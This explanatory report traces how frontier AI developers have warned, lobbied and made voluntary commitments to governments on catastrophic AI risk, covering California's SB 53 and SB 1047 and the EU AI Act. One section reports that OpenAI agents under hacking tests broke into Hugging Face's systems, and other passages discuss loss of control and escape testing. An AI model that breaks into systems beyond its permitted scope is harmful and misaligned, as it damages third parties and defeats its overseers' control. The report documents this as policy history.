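# How frontier AI developers have dealt with government on catastrophic risk: warnings, lobbying, voluntary commitments and the biosecurity letter to Congress

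## Who are the frontier AI developers, and how do they reach lawmakers?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since 2017 their leaders have told lawmakers that such models could cause a catastrophe. In that time the companies have supported some safety laws, opposed others, and published promises about how they would manage the danger themselves. Most of this history is American because most of the companies are, but it also involves European law.

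Six companies matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude; its founders left OpenAI because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), they thought the company was losing its focus on building AI safely. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train their own models. Microsoft is harder to classify because it is a large investor in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models, but its Microsoft AI division also trains models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in many AI companies, is not a frontier developer but spends heavily on AI politics.

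### The terms that laws use

Legislators have mostly defined frontier developers by a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which legal duties apply, because "near the highest capability" is too imprecise for a law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the clearest example. Under the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is in the range of a modern AI chip, would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, while a hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates,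 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate its compute before training starts, and crossing the threshold costs too much for a small firm to do it by accident. But compute is a rough guide to danger, and the California legislature conceded in the act's findings that smaller models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. Developers also seldom publish their training totals, so outsiders often cannot confirm who is over the threshold. The act directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which companies meet them.

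Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death, or of damage on a national scale or larger. Discussion centers on three kinds of harm. A model could help someone make or release a dangerous pathogen, or it could carry out or assist a cyberattack. It could also act against the wishes of its developer or user and evade their attempts to stop it, which is called loss of control.

Each law sets its own threshold for catastrophic risk, which can be much lower than the everyday sense of "catastrophe". SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human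 oversight, or evading control. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The threshold changed while the bill was before the legislature. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis put it at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In outline, the company sets a threshold for a capability that would worry it, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards and reviews whether they are sufficient before releasing the model. Developers wrote the first of these policies voluntarily. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one, follow it, review it every year and explain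 any material change within 30 days.

### The channels of influence

Testimony is the most visible way for a company to reach lawmakers. A committee invites witnesses to a hearing, usually open to the public, where they submit written statements and answer questions. Both enter the record, so anyone can later compare an executive's words with the company's conduct. Private briefings for members and their staff leave no such record, so a company may take a different position there without the public learning of it.

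Written comments go mainly to government agencies. An agency publishes a proposal, invites responses and posts most of what it receives. In July 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement about state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no power to override those laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Developers file comments in the same way. Their comments give a company's considered position in its own words, so they are good evidence of what it was willing to say in public. They are weaker evidence of what it asked for in meetings.

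A company or its allies may also write to a committee, a bill's author or a governor to support a bill, oppose it or ask for amendments. Only some senders publish these letters, but committee papers supply some of the missing information. A September 2025 analysis from the California State Assembly records that SB 53 had lost a requirement for independent audits, among other provisions, "to address opposition concerns". Papers like this show what changed and roughly why, but not which company wanted each deletion.

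Registered lobbying leaves the most systematic record. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must register with Congress if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on federal lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500. Registrants then file a quarterly report (LD-2) and a twice-yearly report on political contributions (LD-203). According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, the quarterly report covers the client, the individual lobbyists, the issues, the money, and the chambers and agencies lobbied. Anyone can search the filings online.

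The U.S. House of Representatives instructs filers of these reports to give the bill number, the title and the sections that interest them, but to identify their contacts they need only write "Senate" or "House of Representatives". The reports don't include the lawmaker's name or the lobbyist's position, so a filing that lists an AI safety bill is consistent with support, opposition or a request to change one clause.

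Some influence never appears in lobbying reports. The law counts a person as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time working for a client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who meets senators on two days in a quarter falls far below the 20 percent threshold. GAO's audit cannot detect this influence either, because it checks filed reports against the filers' own documents and does not look for organizations that failed to register. The reports that are filed are fairly reliable. GAO estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of quarterly reports, though about 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose properly that a lobbyist once held a senior government post.

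Political donations work less directly, by helping to decide who sits in the legislature. A corporation may not give its own money to a federal candidate under US law, but it may run a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary contributions and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have such PACs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from corporations, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two 2010 court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, made super PACs possible.

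Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that these reports do not always show the original source of the money. A nonprofit can give to a super PAC and generally need not name its own donors publicly.

The 2026 congressional elections are an example of the confusion this causes. Two rival networks spent heavily: Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at at least $54 million and Public First's at more than $63 million. Anthropic also gave to Public First Action, which Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*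 describes as a super PAC that got half of its $80 million from the company. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, refers instead to a nonprofit associated with Public First, and reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. If Sledge is right, adding Anthropic's gifts to the network's campaign spending would overstate what the company paid for election advertisements. Executives' gifts are also hard to attribute to their companies, since Brockman's money is his own and both companies stress that they are independent of the groups.

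Trade groups let companies lobby together and indirectly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology companies in Washington and the states, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) shows it using several channels at once. It opposed a Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026, then wrote to the governor in May asking for a veto, which he declined. Its chief economist had already published an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The debate among members that produces the group's public position is usually private. Federal filings reveal little about members' roles, because they must identify an affiliated organization only if it pays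 more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and also takes an active part in planning or controlling it. A member that only pays its dues need not appear.

The last channel is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Such promises can persuade lawmakers that they have time to wait, or serve as a draft for legislation. The California legislature used them as a draft for SB 53, noting in the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. The test results and internal decisions that would show whether a company kept its promise are often not public. SB 53 changes this only in part, because companies may redact trade secrets and security details, and their reports to the state on risks from models used internally are exempt from public records requests.

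### How a bill becomes law, and why states often move first

In Congress, a member introduces a bill and the leadership refers it to one or more committees. The committee may hold hearings, then amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get past committee. A company that wants a clause removed has its best chance at this stage, when few people are watching and the wording isn't settled. Both the House and the Senate must then pass the same text on the floor. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before a final vote, which takes a simple majority. The president can sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Any bill unfinished when a two-year Congress ends expires, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

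Because a bill has to pass so many stages, blocking one is much easier than passing one. The November 2026 elections did not change that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Those are comfortable majorities, but the Senate majority is four votes short of 60, and both are well short of what the Democrats would need to override a veto by President Trump.

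State legislatures follow a similar path from committee to floor to governor, but most can pass an ordinary bill by simple majority, and in many states one party controls both chambers and the governor's office. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who has proposed his own AI safety bill, said at a December 2026 panel that states stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Counts of enacted laws fit his account. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Other trackers report lower totals because there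 is no agreed definition of an AI law. Very few of these laws concern catastrophic risk. California and New York enacted frontier safety laws in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026 that adds yearly outside audits.

A developer that offers the same model nationwide has to deal with every such state, so preemption matters a great deal to the industry. Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress can write it as a ceiling, so that states may not go beyond the federal rules, or as a floor, so that stricter state laws survive. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 with the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law, would have barred new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed turning that clause into a floor. The White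 House has tried to restrain the states without a statute, through lawsuits and by withholding some broadband funds. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, and by the end of November 2026 the administration's campaign had not led to a court ruling on that question.

### Timeline, 2017 to November 2026

In July 2017 Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, warned a meeting of US governors about AI's danger to civilization. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and that July seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.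 Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict frontier safety bill, on September 29, and on December 11 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a national standard on March 20, 2026. On June 3 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI published a letter asking Congress to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Trahan and her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and Trahan released her outline of a revised bill on November 19.

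## What have the developers told legislators about catastrophic risk?

Since 2017 the leaders of AI companies have moved, though not steadily, from warning about AI in general to naming specific dangers and rules. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and in 2025 he asked it for regulation that would not slow the industry. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that people could lose control of the future to AI.

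### 2017 and 2018: warnings with few rules attached

Elon Musk addressed the National Governors Association on July 15, 2017, in a public conversation with Nevada governor Brian Sandoval. Sandoval asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk expected robots to eventually do everything better than people, but he put a larger danger first, calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, quoted a stronger line on the same day, that AI is the greatest risk civilization faces. The transcript lacks that line, so it is probably incomplete, but in both accounts Musk asked governments to step in early.

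Musk did not explain how AI would destroy a civilization. He mentioned robots killing people in the street only as an example of what would finally alarm the public. He said companies would not stop on their own, because one that held back would lose to a competitor that didn't, and its shareholders would ask why it was not going faster. He thought a regulator could solve this by telling every company to pause until the regulator was satisfied that the work was safe. He compared this with aviation, where few people would abolish the regulator and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a bad quarter. Regulators usually arrive after years of harm and public outcry, and Musk thought that would be too late for AI. He did not say when the danger would arrive, which agency should act or which systems it should cover.

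OpenAI's staff took a calmer message to Congress the next year. Jack Clark, then the company's strategy and communications director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, testified before a House subcommittee in April 2018. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) focused on ethics, the workforce, and better measurement and forecasting of AI. Greg Brockman testified on June 26 at a joint hearing of two House science subcommittees. According to the House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), the members wanted to understand the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI.

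Brockman argued in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive sooner than most people thought. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His main evidence was the growth of computing power. An OpenAI study had found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for about six years, a 300,000-fold increase. Under Moore's Law, the older trend in computer hardware, the increase over the same period would have been twelvefold. Brockman did not claim that more computing power alone would produce AGI, and he said it was unwise to be too confident either way.

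Brockman thought the core danger was that AGI could change the world so quickly that people would end up in a bad situation before they noticed where they were heading. He gave two ways this might happen. The systems might not act according to their operators' values, and nobody yet knew how hard that problem would be to solve. Or a military arms race might push someone to deploy AGI without adequately checking that it was safe.

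Brockman's requests were modest compared with that description. He wanted governments to invest in measuring AI progress and to lay a foundation for international coordination. The two were connected, because officials who measured AI in one country would have good reason to talk to their counterparts in another. Neither request would have restricted what OpenAI could build, whereas Musk had asked for a regulator with the power to stop companies.

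### 2023: licenses, tests and biological weapons

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His cautious written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), dealt mostly with OpenAI's products and its work on privacy, child safety, accuracy and security. Near the end, he wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capability. Registration would tell the government which models existed, while licensing would require companies to get its permission. The statement left this important choice open.

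Altman went further in his spoken answers, according to a rush transcript (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that he thought this could happen in many ways. He did not specify any of them or return to the threat of extinction.

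Altman was more exact about the remedy. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, and Altman gave him these:

- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the license away.
- The government would set safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass before its release.
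- Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, although it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as changing a person's behavior or beliefs, or helping to create novel biological agents. He wanted smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects to be exempt from the strictest rules. California later used a compute threshold in SB 53, but that act requires developers to make disclosures, not to get a license.

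Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licensing agency. He came closest to a dated warning when he said he was nervous about disinformation in the 2024 election. Unlike Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators.

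Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it with many academics. The statement showed that the heads of three leading developers were willing to use the word "extinction" in public, but it gave no date, probability or mechanism, and proposed no policy that a legislator could have turned into a bill. Leaving these out allowed people who disagreed about much else to sign it.

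Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023, four days after the White House announced its voluntary commitments. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks by when he expected them. He described privacy, bias and misinformation as existing problems. He said that in two to three years AI could make large-scale destruction easier, above all through biology, and that later still, highly autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole.

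He asked the senators to concentrate on the danger two to three years away. He thought the risk from highly autonomous systems was at least potentially real, and he had signed the extinction statement. But he considered that risk too abstract and distant to make policy about directly, and thought governments could practice on closer dangers. His reasoning helps to explain the developers' later interest in biosecurity.

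The biological warning rested on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in causing biological harm require specialist knowledge that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and they examined whether AI models could supply it. The models of 2023 filled in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei warned that if models kept improving at the same pace, there was a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. Many more people would then be technically able to carry out a large attack.

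Anthropic had added safeguards to its own model, but Amodei did not think careful companies could contain the problem by themselves. Someone could build a model from scratch, steal one, or adapt a powerful open-source model. He asked for strict security rules for developers and tighter control of the chip supply chain. He also wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, in charge. He asked for money to improve the tests because the science behind them was at an early stage.

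Like Altman, Amodei proposed making release depend on passing a test, but he acknowledged more openly that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. He wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He argued that Anthropic should still build AI, under conditions set by the government, partly because adversaries would take over both the technology's power and its dangers if the United States gave it up. Musk had also cited competition, but between companies rather than countries, and concluded that a regulator must slow everyone down.

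### 2025 and 2026: from "does not slow us down" to pacing

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" if it was to keep winning in AI (Fortune, 2025). Fortune contrasted this with 2023, when lawmakers were mainly interested in safety and Altman had proposed his licensing agency. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because an agency that can refuse a license can slow a company down. Altman could reply that he had always meant licensing for later, more powerful models that had not yet arrived. But he had asked Congress in 2023 to prepare for such models, and two years of rapid progress had brought them closer.

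Amodei moved in the other direction, writing in a January 2026 essay of nearly 20,000 words that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. In four years, he wrote, models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

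In that June essay, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for government power to "block or deter deployment" of models that failed. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* presents this as one of his strongest calls for regulation. The wording was blunter than before, but the substance was not very new. In 2023 Amodei had already suggested a law requiring models to meet certain standards before deployment, and such a law has no effect unless someone can block the models that fail.

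#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were being tested on their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

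In 2023 senators asked witnesses what might go wrong and what rules they would like, and Altman gave escape onto outside computers as an example of something to test for. Three years later, the break-in at another company, Hugging Face, gave legislators a real attack to investigate. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, who had been the senior Republican at both 2023 hearings, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). His inquiry concerned what OpenAI's systems had done, which can be checked in the company's records. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations also called for stronger protections after the breach, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

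The senator's inquiry made loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, which is how Amodei had feared it might sound to senators in 2023. But one senator's inquiry does not show that Congress as a whole had changed its mind.

#### Calls to slow down

Public appeals that summer also addressed the speed of AI development. In July, AI company employees published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and on September 12 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI, an Indian news agency, summarized the essay's three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026): outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that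 OpenAI would do the same.

The other two steps need other people's agreement because, as Musk told the governors in 2017, a company that slows down alone may fall behind. But Musk wanted a regulator to impose a pause on everyone, whereas the essay's second step relies on competitors agreeing on a pace among themselves. Altman's endorsement also differed from his request to the Senate sixteen months earlier, and it came only days after OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation.

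#### The Security Council briefing

On September 23, 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in New York at a meeting France convened. The council is not a legislature, but its members include the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. It had held meetings on the subject since 2023.

Altman put loss of control first. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and reports that he warned against accepting too much risk just because the benefits were large. He was also worried about concentrated power. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports his argument that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He called in general terms for democratic governments to make the most important decisions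 and to cooperate internationally, but he did not revive the details of his 2023 licensing plan in the remarks these outlets quoted.

Amodei warned that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons and that models could become too capable for their developers to control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree to prohibit AI-assisted work on biological weapons and to test models by the same standards. He also asked for better methods of evaluation and verification, and for a system through which countries could report serious incidents to each other. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe.

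Two other speakers disputed parts of this account. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He sees the race as the result of choices, including the companies' own. This is a serious objection to Amodei's 2023 argument for building AI, since a company that joins a race also gives its rivals a reason to move faster. But even if Bengio is right, one company might not be able to end the race by leaving it.

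Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, disagreed about the remedy. He said his company had relied on a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. He concluded that the world needs open-source AI for its defense. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that powerful open-source models could help people who wanted to cause harm. Both can be right, because a model without restrictions is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a rule that limits one group will often limit the other.

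The American government rejected the idea of a global regulator. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that countries should build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices. Britain, France and China spoke more favorably of international rules or cooperation. But the United States can veto the council's resolutions, so the council was unlikely to make the requests binding.

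### How the warnings changed, and which could be checked

| Date | Speaker and forum | Harm named | Timing given | Measure requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Musk, US governors | Risk to the existence of civilization | None | A regulator that can make all companies pause |
| April 2018 | Clark, House subcommittee | None specific; broad challenges for ethics and work | None | Better measurement and forecasting |
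| June 2018 | Brockman, House subcommittees | Change too rapid to steer; an arms race | AGI possibly sooner than expected | Measurement and international coordination |
| May 2023 | Altman, Senate subcommittee | Significant harm to the world; manipulation; novel biological agents | None for catastrophe | Licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others, public statement | Extinction | None | None beyond making it a global priority |
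| July 2023 | Amodei, Senate subcommittee | Biological attack; later, loss of control | Two to three years for biology | Mandatory tests, security rules, supply-chain controls |
| May 2025 | Altman, Senate | Falling behind in AI | None | Regulation that does not slow the industry |
| June 2026 | Amodei, public essay | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Third-party tests and power to block a model |
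| September 2026 | Amodei, public essay | Development faster than safety work can follow | None | Embedded evaluators, industry coordination, global cooperation |
| September 2026 | Altman and Amodei, UN Security Council | Loss of control, biological weapons, concentrated power | None | International testing standards and incident reporting |

Musk's remarks and Brockman's testimony do not mention biological weapons, but most of the warnings from 2023 onward do. Loss of control comes up throughout the period, though in 2018 it was a research problem and by 2026 it was the subject of a Senate inquiry. The developers asked for binding limits in 2017 and 2023, for restraint by government in 2025, and for limits again in 2026, with more of an international element.

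Most of the warnings are too vague to test. Neither Musk's remarks nor the written testimony of Brockman, Altman and Amodei included a probability of catastrophe. In January 2026 Amodei claimed that danger was considerably closer than in 2023, but he gave no way to measure how much closer. Two forecasts were specific enough for outsiders to examine later.

Brockman told the House in 2018 that the computing power available for AI could keep increasing substantially every year for at least five years. He also expected the existing trend to continue, with computing power doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about elevenfold a year. Five years later Amodei told the Senate that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, while chip speed doubled every one to two years. Multiplied together, those rates give growth of roughly three- to tenfold a year. By these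 figures the five-year forecast was right, although growth had probably slowed somewhat. Amodei is not an independent judge of the forecast, because he was lead author on the OpenAI study that Brockman had cited. The forecast also covered only the speed of progress, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether the danger was real.

Amodei's biological forecast matters more to legislators and is harder to score. For the period from July 2025 to July 2026, he predicted a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in every missing step if nobody put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic had begun adding safeguards before he testified, so the absence of an attack by July 2026 would not prove him wrong. A fair check would need an agreed list of the missing steps, and tests comparing what people can do with a model whose safeguards are switched off with what they can do without AI. Amodei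 gave the public only an outline of Anthropic's findings but offered senators the details in private briefings, so senators who accepted were better placed to check the forecast than people who had only read the testimony.

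## What did they do when states and the EU wrote binding rules?

When legislators drafted binding rules, most of the developers that had warned of catastrophe tried to narrow the rules or stop them. Anthropic was a partial exception. It helped rewrite California's SB 1047 in 2024 and then judged the amended bill probably worth having, while OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that relies on disclosure, although trade groups resisted that one too.

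### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems largely by what people use them for. Systems with "high risk" uses, such as some in hiring and education, are subject to duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that trains such a model or the company that uses it for a high-risk purpose.

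OpenAI lobbied the European Commission over the EU's AI Act in 2022, before it released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the lobbying using Commission records that TIME magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high risk. In September the company followed up with a seven-page white paper that discussed GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use.

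OpenAI asked officials to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It wanted them to rely instead on a separate duty to label AI-generated content. It also wanted to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment. And it sought exemptions in education and employment so that, for instance, drafting exam questions for a person to review would not count as high risk.

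The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 matched what OpenAI wanted on the main points. It left out the amendment on human-looking content, and it gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, without treating them as inherently high risk. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Google and Microsoft wanted much the same thing, so OpenAI's paper may not have caused the changes.

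In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. That month he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark. His Senate testimony contrasts sharply with the white paper, but the white paper was written eight months earlier, and the parts that TIME described dealt with labels, exams and job descriptions, not catastrophe. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made the more telling criticism that OpenAI described its safeguards to officials at length and called them "industry-leading", but objected when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

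In November 2023, after the Parliament's vote, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct. The final Act kept binding duties, with heavier ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's later threshold. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

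### What SB 1047 would have required

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill put duties on whoever trained a powerful model, regardless of how customers used it, which was the opposite of the approach OpenAI had urged on the EU. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. State Assembly committee staff wrote in June 2024 that no model that advanced was yet known to exist.

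The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model doing something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other harms of similar severity.

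As the bill stood in June, a developer's duties followed the life of a model:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and unsafe modification, and build in the ability to shut it down completely. It also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, which named the tests it would run and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2028 it would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.
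- After release, it had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. A new Frontier Model Division would have overseen developers and accredited the auditors, and the attorney general could have sued violators. The version that reached the governor would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

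Much of this was close to what Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023, but SB 1047 was milder in that it did not require a license. A developer would have decided for itself whether to release a model, and would have had to defend that decision afterward.

### How Anthropic changed the bill

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It called its position "Support if Amended" and promised to support the bill if lawmakers made every change on a long list, but said it might or might not support the bill if they didn't make them all.

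Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalize a company for weak precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic also argued that a new agency that had never built a frontier model might impose rules that were burdensome, ineffective or both.

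Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer had failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a substandard plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

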